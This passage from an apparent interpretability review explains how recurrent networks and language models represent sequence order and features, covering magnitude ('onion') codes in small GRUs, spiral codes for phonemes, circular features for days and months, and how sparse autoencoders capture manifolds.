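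A network with a separate subspace for each position will also pass the test for pairs, because the extra material that a pair swap copies is the same in both inputs. The high pair scores at 512 and 1,024 units are therefore no evidence that those networks store pairs. The clearest evidence for pair storage comes from the 256-unit networks, which pass the test for pairs but mostly fail the test for single positions. A linear probe still recovers 89 per cent of whole sequences from their states, so each token is linearly readable even though the network evidently doesn't keep it in its own subspace.

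Neither hypothesis explains the networks with 48 and 64 units, where both kinds of swap worked at most 1 per cent of the time.

### Gates that close gradually

The third hypothesis came from looking at the update gates. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates close sharply, at different times for different coordinates. A coordinate whose gate is 1 up to the second token and 0 afterwards keeps its candidate value from the second step for the rest of the sequence. Groups of such coordinates give each position its own subspace. In a 64-unit network, all the gates close together and gradually over the sequence.

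The unrolled GRU equation shows how this could encode order. In each coordinate, a token's weight in the final state is its own gate value multiplied by the value of $1 - z$ at every later step. Suppose the gate takes the values 1, 0.29 and 0.10 over three tokens. The first token's weight is 1 × 0.71 × 0.90 = 0.64, the second's is 0.29 × 0.90 = 0.26 and the third's is 0.10, so each weight is about 0.4 times the one before. If the gate stayed at 0.5 throughout, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the newest token would dominate. When a network has to repeat a sequence in its original order, the oldest token should dominate, and gates that close at the right rate produce this pattern.

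The calculation assumes that the candidate depends mostly on the current token. It also shows that a network could combine the two gate patterns, using gate coordinates that close at different times to separate positions by direction and coordinates that close together to separate them by size.

### Storing and peeling a sequence

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model to show that size alone can hold a sequence. The model has a memory vector and a separate number, the current scale. The scale is 1 for the first token and shrinks by a factor $\gamma = 0.4$ for each later one. After $L$ tokens with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the memory is

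$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \gamma^{\,j-1} x_j$$

During output, the model writes the token with the highest reading and receives that token as its next input. It then subtracts the token, using the same scale for each position as when it stored the sequence.

If the vectors for a and b are orthogonal and have length 1, the memory of the sequence b, a, b is b + 0.4a + 0.16b, or 1.16b + 0.4a. The model recovers the sequence in three steps.

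| Step | Memory | Reading for b | Reading for a | Output | Subtracted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16b + 0.4a | 1.16 | 0.4 | b | 1 × b |
| 2 | 0.16b + 0.4a | 0.16 | 0.4 | a | 0.4 × a |
| 3 | 0.16b | 0.16 | 0 | b | 0.16 × b |

No subspace of this memory contains only the third token. The component along b is 1.16, and replacing it with the component from another sequence would change both the first and third positions. A search for one subspace per position therefore fails on such a code, although whether the code counts as "nonlinear" depends on the definition.

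The method works for any sequence if $\gamma$ is below 0.5. Let $s$ be the scale of the next token due. All the later tokens together have a total scale of at most

$$s(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots) = s\,\frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

which is smaller than $s$ exactly when $\gamma < 0.5$. Even if every later token is the same wrong symbol, its reading stays below that of the right one. With $\gamma = 0.4$ it can reach only two-thirds of $s$. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the sequence a, b, b, b gives a reading of 1 for a and 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176 for b, so the model would wrongly write b first.

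The same inequality means no two sets of positions have the same total scale. A component of 1.16 can only come from positions one and three, so the memory contains the full sequence even though no position has its own direction.

The argument requires the token vectors to be perpendicular and equally long, which is possible for thirty tokens in a state with 48 or 64 dimensions. Csordás and colleagues let five copies of the toy model learn their own token vectors and output weights, and all five reached perfect accuracy on held-out sequences.

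Numerical precision sets another limit. In the toy model, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.00066. Adding that to a coordinate near 1 would have no effect in the 16-bit bf16 format, which holds only two or three significant decimal digits. The researchers report that their GRUs can use such codes even in bf16, and they suggest that many redundant coordinates, each rounded separately, jointly preserve what a single one would lose. They did not measure how long a sequence a GRU could store this way.

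### Replacing a token at its own scale

The toy model shows that a magnitude code can work, and an intervention on the trained GRUs tests whether they use one. If a network stores tokens by scale, changing the token at position $j$ should require adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, multiplied by the scale for position $j$:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + \delta$$

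Here $E$ is a table with one vector per token. The vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ set how each coordinate's scale changes with position, with powers taken entry by entry. The researchers trained all of these from scratch for the intervention, without changing the GRU.

In the toy memory 1.16b + 0.4a, adding 0.4(c − a) changes the middle token and gives b, c, b. Adding 0.16(c − b) changes the last token and gives b, a, c. Adding 1 × (c − b) changes the first token and gives c, a, b. The last two edits point in the same direction and differ only in length.

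The formula is fairly restrictive. For a 64-unit network it has 2,176 parameters, while a table with a separately fitted vector for each of the 270 pairings of token and position would have 17,280. The formula still works well on the smallest networks, as these intervention accuracies from Csordás and colleagues show.

| What the intervention replaces | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
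|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each adjacent pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A token at a learned scale | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The first and last rows are not quite comparable, because the test of single-position subspaces usually replaces several tokens at once and the scale test replaces one. The test of pairs also replaces one token, so it is the fairer comparison with the scale test. At 64 units, the test of pairs still scores 1 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the scale test.

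A difference that is harder to remove is that a subspace swap copies values the network computed on another input, whereas the scale edit adds vectors that the researchers trained to produce the right output. Csordás and colleagues prove that their edit is equivalent to an interchange intervention in different coordinates, with one slot for each position's token vector and one for the rest of the state. The state is a weighted sum of these slots, so changing slot $j$ changes the state by exactly $s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$. But, as they acknowledge, the new vector comes from the learned table and not from the network's state on the source input. The edit therefore shows that the decoder responds to changes of this form, but it is less direct evidence that the encoder produces states of this form.

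As a control, the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, and accuracy at 64 units fell from 87 to 21 per cent. Fixing them makes the exponential term constant, but as the formula is written, the scale still changes linearly with position, at a fixed slope. The result shows that the intervention needs a learned dependence on position, but not whether that dependence has to be exponential.

### Reading the sequence from the state

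If small GRUs store order by scale, a linear probe should have trouble reading their states, and a probe that removes tokens one at a time should succeed. Csordás and colleagues tried five decoders. Two, a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a simple nonlinear network), had to read the whole sequence from the state at once. Two were newly trained GRU decoders, only one of which received its own outputs. The fifth, a probe based on the onion hypothesis, repeatedly identifies the dominant token and subtracts that token's vector at the learned scale.

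They ran the same probes on a second set of GRUs that had never received their own outputs and instead got a meaningless padding token at every step of the output phase. The table below gives the share of sequences each probe decoded from 64-unit networks.

| Probe | Networks trained with output feedback | Networks trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| MLP | 4% | 95% |
| GRU without its own outputs | 25% | 98% |
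| Peeling probe | 97% | 96% |
| GRU with its own outputs | 98% | 100% |

The contrast in the first row is the strongest probe evidence for a magnitude code. Although both sets of networks have the same size and task, a linear map can read the states of the networks without feedback almost entirely, but not the states of those with feedback. The peeling probe's 97 per cent is weak evidence on its own, because the probe does just as well on the networks without feedback, whose codes are mostly linear.

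The linear probe may also have learned something despite its score of 1 per cent. That score must refer to whole sequences, since guessing would get one token in 30 right. A probe that got each of six tokens right half the time, independently, would decode fewer than 2 per cent of sequences. In a magnitude code, the first token should be easy to read and the later ones progressively harder. This matches Zhang and McCoy's gated networks, where probes were generally weakest for the tokens that the decoder had to output late.

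The results of Csordás and colleagues suggest that a decoder without feedback has difficulty learning to read an onion representation. This is weaker than their conclusion that such a decoder cannot read one at all. Their GRU decoder without feedback reached 25 per cent accuracy at 64 units and 86 per cent at 128. In the toy model, the memory determines the sequence uniquely, so some nonlinear function must recover the sequence in a single step, but the probes they trained did not find one.

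Interventions on the networks without feedback agree with the probes. At 64 units, swapping pairs worked in 95 per cent of cases, swapping single positions in 37 per cent and the scale edit in 41 per cent. At 128 units, both kinds of subspace swap worked every time. The search for subspaces therefore works in a state this small when the network has learned a linear code, which answers the objection that the negative results might reflect a failure of the search.

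At 48 units, however, no method explains the networks without feedback. Both kinds of subspace swap worked less than a fifth of the time, and the scale edit did only slightly better. This weakens the control at 48 units, the smallest size, so the case for a magnitude code is stronger at 64 units.

### Does lack of space explain the code?

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use scale because they have too few dimensions to give each token a separate direction in each position. That would take 300 directions by their count, although 30 tokens and nine positions make 270, and a 64-unit state has only 64 dimensions. A magnitude code needs only 30 directions, one per token, which it reuses at different scales.

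Csordás and colleagues' own control is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. They report that the 64-unit networks without feedback used linear codes and repeated 100 per cent (rounded) of sequences, slightly better than the 97 per cent for networks with feedback. So 64 dimensions are enough for a linear solution, and training can find one. Limited space does seem to matter at 48 units, where accuracy without feedback fell to 88 per cent and varied widely between runs, compared with a steady 95 per cent with feedback.

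Counting one perpendicular direction per token also overstates how many dimensions a linear code needs. A decoder that only has to pick the right token out of 30 could do so with the tokens evenly spaced around a circle, since each would still have the highest reading along its own direction. At two dimensions per position, nine positions would take up 18. Neighbouring tokens on the circle would be close together, so a real network would benefit from more dimensions, but 64 units allow about seven per position.

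The better-supported explanation is that feedback makes a magnitude code usable and limited space favors it. Without feedback, a decoder would have to keep track of its own outputs internally to subtract them, and the networks in that condition learned something else. With feedback, small networks used a magnitude code even at a size where a linear code was available. The reason is unknown. Training may find gates that all close together more easily than gates that close on a schedule, but Csordás and colleagues did not test this.

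### Large networks and ordered access

The biggest problem for the magnitude view is that the scale edit also works on large networks. It succeeds in 94 per cent of cases at 1,024 units, where subspace swaps clearly show that each position has its own linear subspace. A successful scale edit is therefore not enough to show that a network stores order by magnitude.

The reason is that the formula gives each coordinate its own scale. If different coordinates shrink at different rates, the token's vector changes direction as well as length. In an extreme case with two coordinates, the scale is $2 - j$ in the first and $j - 1$ in the second. Position 1 then has the scales (1, 0) and position 2 has (0, 1), so each position has its own coordinate. Setting $g = 0$, $\beta = (-1, 1)$ and $\delta = (2, -1)$ in the formula gives exactly these scales. Csordás and colleagues give a similar explanation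 for their large networks. Gates in all their networks start open and close in order, and a mixture of different decay rates can approximate even sharp closures.

The scale edit can still fail on the networks without feedback, where it reached only 24 per cent at 48 units, 41 per cent at 64 and 76 per cent at 128, though it rose to 98 per cent at 1,024. So it helps somewhat to distinguish codes in small networks, but very little in large ones. The conclusion about the small GRUs therefore depends on all the results together. Subspace swaps and linear probes both fail on them while the scale edit works, and swaps and probes succeed on networks of the same size that learned without feedback.

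Even there, direction may play some part. An edit with a single scale for all coordinates would test pure magnitude, but Csordás and colleagues did not report one. Their scale edit also fails in 13 per cent of cases at 64 units, and they do not say what distinguishes these cases.

A magnitude code also allows only ordered access. To read the fifth token, a decoder first has to identify and subtract the four before it, and a mistake on one can cause mistakes on those that follow. Ordered access is enough for repeating a sequence, or for reversing one if the newest token is largest. Csordás and colleagues accept that the code is not a general storage mechanism and may be of little use in more complex tasks. For instance, it would be of little help to a language model that has to retrieve a name from the middle of a document.

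They are less willing to accept that the code is peculiar to small networks. Large language models represent a very large number of features in relatively few dimensions, so they may face similar pressure to reuse directions. This comparison is a reasonable motive to look for such codes in language models. But the control without feedback showed that limited space is only part of the explanation, and the GRUs' task also matched the one way the code can be accessed.

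### English words and other architectures

Follow-up work on recurrent networks is scarce, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the GRU experiment. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) includes Csordás and colleagues' GRUs as the only recurrent network in its table of evidence for and against linear features. The closest extension is *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), which tests the onion hypothesis on an LSTM that repeats English words.

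The LSTM has 128 units and was trained on the 30,000 most frequent English words, spelled out in 42 phonemes (speech sounds and related symbols). It also repeats 97 per cent of invented words that follow English sound patterns. Momeni and colleagues first measured how much each phoneme changes the network's memory. The change is largest for the first phoneme and shrinks for later ones, as the onion hypothesis predicts. The changes don't shrink in three untrained networks of the same design, so the pattern comes from training.

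In the LSTM, a phoneme's direction changes with its position, whereas the hypothesis of a pure magnitude code predicts the same direction everywhere. The directions are similar at neighbouring positions but approach a right angle at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's contribution both shrinks and rotates with position. Sharma and colleagues found similar spirals in linear networks, but there the rotation depends on an input's age rather than its position from the start of the word.

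To test the proposal, they used the same kind of additive edit to replace single phonemes, for example turning "ant" into "ast". Swapping one-position subspaces never worked for artificial target words and worked in 10 per cent of cases for real ones. The onion formula worked in 63 per cent of cases for artificial words and 90 per cent for real ones, and the spiral in 72 and 93 per cent. The spiral did better mainly from the fourth position onwards, where the scales of successive positions are close together.

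Momeni and colleagues also compared other rules for how the edit may vary with position. These are the accuracies for artificial target words, from single training runs.

| How the edit may vary with position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One number per position, the same for all coordinates | 0.635 |
| Onion formula | 0.650 |
| Exponential decay to a fixed baseline | 0.651 |
| Straight line in each coordinate | 0.658 |
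| Spiral | 0.729 |
| A free vector for each position | 0.773 |

The first row tests magnitude alone, because a single number per position cannot change a phoneme's direction. The GRU experiment had no such test. The single number achieves over four-fifths of the free vector's accuracy, so in this network scale accounts for most of what an additive edit can do, and direction for some of the rest. The straight line does as well as the exponential formulas, so the exact shape of the decay seems not to matter much here, although it looks essential in the toy model.

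The evidence for rotation is weaker than the evidence for scale. Adding rotation to the exponential decay raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the onion formula lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. An edit with rotation reduces to the plain edit when the angle is zero, so it should never do worse if training finds the best settings. Differences of a few points may therefore reflect how easily each formula trains or generalises.

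The English words used in training also affect the scores. When Momeni and colleagues excluded targets with three-phoneme combinations that never occur in the training words, the spiral's accuracy rose from 72 to 87 per cent. When both words were real, the onion and spiral formulas each exceeded 99 per cent. Many edits may therefore fail because the decoder tends not to produce un-English words, rather than because the formulas misdescribe how the network stores position. These results come from one trained network, and the researchers caution that networks of other sizes or designs may learn something different.

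Recordings from the auditory cortex of nine people listening to short sentences showed a similar pattern. Across 59 electrodes, the change in response from one phoneme to the next became smaller later in a word (a rank correlation of −0.38 over 1,110 phonemes). This was not just because later phonemes are more predictable. The correlation shows that response size carries information about position, but not that the brain uses that information. The data were too sparse to test for rotation.

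In transformers, the evidence for magnitude codes is limited and mixed. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests whether five attention heads, the components that move information between positions, encode position in the size of their outputs. It finds only weak correlations between size and position, of at most 0.31, and instead reports a smooth curve in two fixed dimensions. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that size encodes a word's depth in the grammatical structure of a sentence.

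A magnitude code can survive the rescaling in many transformers, which sets each activation to a standard size before the next layer reads it. Rescaling erases information held in an activation's overall length, but an onion representation depends on the relative sizes of its components, which rescaling preserves. Csordás and colleagues' peeling probe normalises the state in this way before it identifies each token, and it still decodes 97 per cent of the sequences from their 64-unit networks.

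## The case for curved features that fill several dimensions

Researchers who hold the third view accept the linear representation hypothesis's claim that an activation is a sum of features, but not its claim that each feature is one direction scaled up or down. They think a term in the sum can also be a point on a manifold such as a circle.

Nearly all the evidence comes from transformer language models. The closest recurrent examples are the spirals that Sharma and colleagues found in linear networks and that Momeni and colleagues proposed for their LSTM. Recurrent networks can also store a continuous value as a position on a ring of stable states, called an attractor, but this mainly describes how the state moves.

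### Sums of shapes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the idea as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of features present in the input, $m_i$ is a point on the manifold for feature $i$, and the function $f_i$ places that manifold in activation space. If a manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin, then $f_i(m_i)$ is always a multiple of one fixed vector. If every manifold is a ray, the formula becomes a weighted sum of directions, so the linear hypothesis is the special case in which each feature fills one dimension. A circle fills two dimensions, even though a single angle specifies a point on it.

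For example, a circle of radius 1 can represent the days of the week, with Monday at angle zero and each later day a seventh of a turn further round.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

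The two coordinates together identify every day, but neither means anything alone. The first has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. The second has a different value for each day, but it orders them Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. Rotating the axes would give another pair that works just as well.

The circle as a whole has a meaningful structure, since moving two days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day. Adding a fixed vector can't produce the same result for every day. The step from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97), and taking that step again from Wednesday leads to (−1.45, 1.95), far outside the circle.

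A linear probe can read this code easily, unlike the code in the smallest GRUs, because the dot product with a day's own direction is 1 for that day and at most 0.62 for any other. But a researcher who looks only for directions would find seven detectors, one for each day, and miss the order of the days.

### A test for features that do not split

A group of coordinates can be one multi-dimensional feature or several separate features. Latitude and longitude, for example, fill a plane but may be two features rather than one. In 2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, proposed a criterion for distinguishing the two cases and started the current argument about multi-dimensional features in language models.

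They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are either statistically independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or form a mixture in which they are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, while separate directions for each breed of dog would form a mixture. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way.

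The weekday circle is irreducible because its coordinates are not independent and it is not a mixture. A first coordinate of 0.62 narrows the day to Tuesday or Sunday, so the coordinates depend on each other even though their correlation is zero. A mixture would put many of the points on or near one straight line, but no line passes through more than two of the seven.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. To find candidates, they grouped the atoms of a sparse autoencoder by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting point clouds.

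In the language model GPT-2, circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. The researchers had already spotted these circles by eye, so the ranking mostly confirms that the test detects clear cases. They found few other interpretable shapes and could not say whether more exist. The test is also purely statistical, so a shape it classes as irreducible might play no part in the model's computation.

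To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers located the circle in the activation at the word for the day or month. They then moved that activation's point on the circle to another day's position and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. Mistral's answer also tracked the point's angle when they placed it at positions on the plane that no real day occupies.

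The plane therefore carries enough information for later layers to identify the day named in the question. The experiment does not show how those layers use it. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

### Shapes in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues looked for more shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where each activation has 4,096 coordinates. They wrote prompts that varied little except in one quantity, such as the temperature outside or a person's age, and plotted the activations along their top few principal components, the directions in which they varied most. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl with hue changing around it. Geographical coordinates formed a branching tree. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length each formed a line.

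The lines are weaker evidence than the circle and the helix, because a straight line is an ordinary linear feature plus a constant, and only a curved line needs extra dimensions. The researchers also chose the concepts in advance and wrote prompts to isolate them, so the results show that such shapes exist but not what share of the model's features they make up.

To test whether the shapes affect the model's behaviour, researchers moved an activation from one average position to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and recorded the model's predictions. The probabilities changed smoothly and, for temperature, shifted across words from "freezing" to "burning".

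*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares moving activations along a fitted curve with moving them along a straight line. On questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", the researchers moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, probability passed through the days in between. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any nearby day.

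This is because the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, (−0.14, 0.17), is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, where no day gives a strong reading. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect when a language model's predictions follow a bell curve. Moving in a straight line from activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 made the predictions at 500 too spread out, while a curved path kept their shape.

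These experiments are good evidence that adding a fixed vector can move an activation to a position the model never produces on its own. They show how the model responds to positions on and off the curve, but not how it computes an answer from a question.

### Three ways to cover a curve with straight atoms

A sparse autoencoder can only add atoms together, but it can still reconstruct a curved shape. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which differ in how they divide the reconstruction among the atoms.

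| Arrangement | Atoms used for the whole shape | Atoms active at any one point |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About as many as the dimensions it fills | The same group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many | One or a few, different in each region |
| Dilution | Many | Overlapping groups that change along the shape |

With compact capture, a circle needs two atoms in principle, and their coefficients act as coordinates. Because the coefficients can't be negative, two atoms alone can represent only a wedge of the plane, so the autoencoder also has to shift its starting point or add atoms that point the opposite way. With shattering, each day might have its own atom. Dilution also spreads the shape over many atoms, but each atom covers a wider region and several are active at each point.

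The researchers prove that capture is possible under restrictive conditions. Suppose a shape fills $k$ dimensions and the dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span exactly those dimensions. If every pair of atoms has a dot product below $1/(2k - 1)$ in absolute value, then a low reconstruction error guarantees capture. A circle fills two dimensions, so its limit is one-third. Seven atoms pointing at the seven days of the week exceed that limit, because neighbouring atoms have a dot product of 0.62. The proof also assumes that an ideal procedure, rather than the trained encoder, chooses the atoms.

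To see which arrangement training produces, the researchers built artificial data from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices. They placed six versions of each, 48 shapes in total, in a 128-dimensional space. They then trained autoencoders with 512 atoms, varying how many could be active at once from 3 to 25, and tested them on sums of four shapes. When few atoms could be active, unrelated shapes shared atoms, which produced shattering. Allowing a moderate number produced compact capture, and allowing many produced dilution.

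The best number of active atoms is less clear. Capture scores peaked near four, but the statistical links between atoms separated the shapes most cleanly at about 8 to 16. Four shapes that fill an average of 2.6 dimensions each should together need about ten active atoms.

The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, and none achieved compact capture. Adding atoms kept increasing the share of a shape's variance they explained, even when the atoms well outnumbered the dimensions the shape fills, which is the pattern of dilution. Among the atoms for calendar years, some were active every tenth year and so tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade. In the temperature example from *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, one atom represents cold weather at one end of the curve and another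 represents extreme heat at the other.

Dilution could explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different atoms. Bhalla and colleagues found that the atoms' directions agreed little across autoencoders, but the coordinates that the atoms jointly gave to points on a given shape agreed strongly. A shape can therefore be a stable property of the model even when the atoms covering it vary between autoencoders.

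### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If a shape is spread over many atoms, a researcher has to find out which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions, but atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and the two atoms of a compact capture may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues used the pattern of activity instead. They set $s_i$ to 1 when atom $i$ is active and to −1 when it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

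$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often an atom is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how two atoms are related after accounting for the other atoms, so two atoms that are active together only because each is active with a third get a coupling near zero. Atoms that capture a shape together have positive couplings because they are active at the same time, while atoms that shatter it have negative couplings because when one is active, the others are not. The method groups atoms by strong couplings of either sign.

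In a test on nine atoms, three from each of three known shapes, the Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the groups best, and similarity of direction failed. Applied without labels to a full dictionary, the method recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a new shape that seems to encode how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

The test is small, with only nine atoms, and dilution is the hardest case for the method because it mixes positive and negative couplings within a group. The paper therefore calls this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable" and treats it as a workaround until researchers have decomposition methods that use shapes as basic units.

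### Whether shapes use up the dictionary

Covering a shape with many atoms could also leave fewer for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this as dividing $N$ atoms among features. They assumed that the $i$th most common feature occurs with frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that giving it $n_i$ atoms reduces its error to $n_i^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, the error keeps falling slowly as many more atoms are added.

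The best division minimises $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more atom must be equally useful wherever it goes, so $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for every feature, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the autoencoder finds grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common features each keep a fixed share of the atoms as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an autoencoder with a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features.

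In one simulation, a single very common feature was a manifold with a small $\beta$, and every other feature needed just one atom. An autoencoder with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the feature. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle of fixed radius, adding atoms kept reducing the loss, even after there were dozens. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the benefit stopped at about two atoms per dimension, or four for a circle. The second case looks more realistic because the circular features in GPT-2 form cones, where the distance from the centre varies with the strength of the feature.

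The researchers leave the question open for real autoencoders. They suggest that $\alpha$ is 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often atoms in published dictionaries are active. This estimate is doubtful because they measured frequencies that fall with rank to the power −0.57 to −0.74, and their formula sets that power at $-(1 + \alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. They also checked one set of dictionaries for large numbers of nearly parallel atoms, the expected sign of atoms concentrating on a shape, and found few. Together with the dilution in Llama, this suggests that real autoencoders use more atoms for a shape than necessary, but probably not most of the dictionary.

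### Circles that come from the data

A network may arrange months in a circle simply because of how words occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words found in passages of text. One network compressed a vocabulary of 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions, and its directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

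"January" appears more often near "February" and "December" than near "August". When correlations depend only on distance around a cycle, the principal components are sines and cosines, and the leading pair traces a circle. This circle is already present in the words' co-occurrence counts, and the network learns it from them.

Overlap between features can improve reconstruction, whereas the usual picture of superposition treats it as a source of error. If "December" and "Christmas" overlap, "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct because the words often occur together. Adding a negative constant and applying a ReLU can remove the remaining false readings. In passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" 81 per cent of the time.

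Sharing directions this way also needs smaller weights, so training that penalises large weights favours it. With more dimensions available, the month directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. A month circle can therefore depend on the number of dimensions available as well as on the order of the months.

Other shapes arise because a task requires them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities for the network to learn from. The network arranged the cities as a map. Keeping only the two map coordinates and averaging out everything else reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing only the coordinates reduced it to 22 per cent.

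A researcher can't tell from a plot alone whether a circle reflects word statistics or a quantity the network uses in its calculations. Prieto and colleagues could compare the two because they designed both tasks, and they leave the same question about large models to future work.

### Which circle Llama uses to add

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, including Bhalla and Fel, studied calendar arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the model computes the answer to "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning halfway round the month circle.

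They first located where the model combines its two inputs. Using interchange interventions on learned subspaces, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95 per cent success just before one component of layer 18. Just after that component, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the subspace for the answer appeared. They found the month circle at the word for the starting month, but at the end of the question, where the model does the addition, they found no circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

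The clearest evidence comes from swaps between calendar questions and plain sums. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from month questions into sums, the model never produced a month, and it produced the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

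These swaps also gave different results for sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, so they would share a point on a twelve-month circle, but they produced different numbers when copied into plain addition. For some questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied subspace still gave the correct sum of 30 in 63 per cent of interventions.

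The addition does involve circles, but these circles represent numbers. Linear probes trained on plain sums found coordinates that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, the number 14 sits at position 0 on the circle of period 2, at 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10, and at 14 on the circle of period 20. Changing these coordinates also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. However, Feucht and colleagues had to make the change ten times as strong as the natural signal, which suggests that the coordinates aren't the whole mechanism.

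They traced the sums to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that component. Switching these off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas switching off all the component's other neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group writes its part of the answer to its own plane. The result is close to a sum of circles in separate planes, which is what the additive mixture of manifolds describes.

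The result is compatible with the earlier interventions on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word for the day, which changed the day the model took as its input. A model that reads a day from the circle, converts it to a number and then adds would respond the same way. It could also pass through neighbouring days under steering if nearby points on the circle convert to nearby numbers. In Llama, then, the calendar circle appears to store days and months, while the addition takes place on other shapes, found only by searching for the subspaces that affect the answer.

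The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It also does not establish how the model converts 14 to February, the step where a twelve-month circle would be most useful.

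## The case for studying how the state moves

A list of features, whether directions, scales or circles, describes a hidden state at one moment. How that state changes depends on the update rule, which computational neuroscientists have long treated as the main thing to explain. They study a recurrent network as a dynamical system, asking where its states settle and how inputs push them from one resting state to another.

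### A single unit that stores a bit

Take a network with one unit and the update

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

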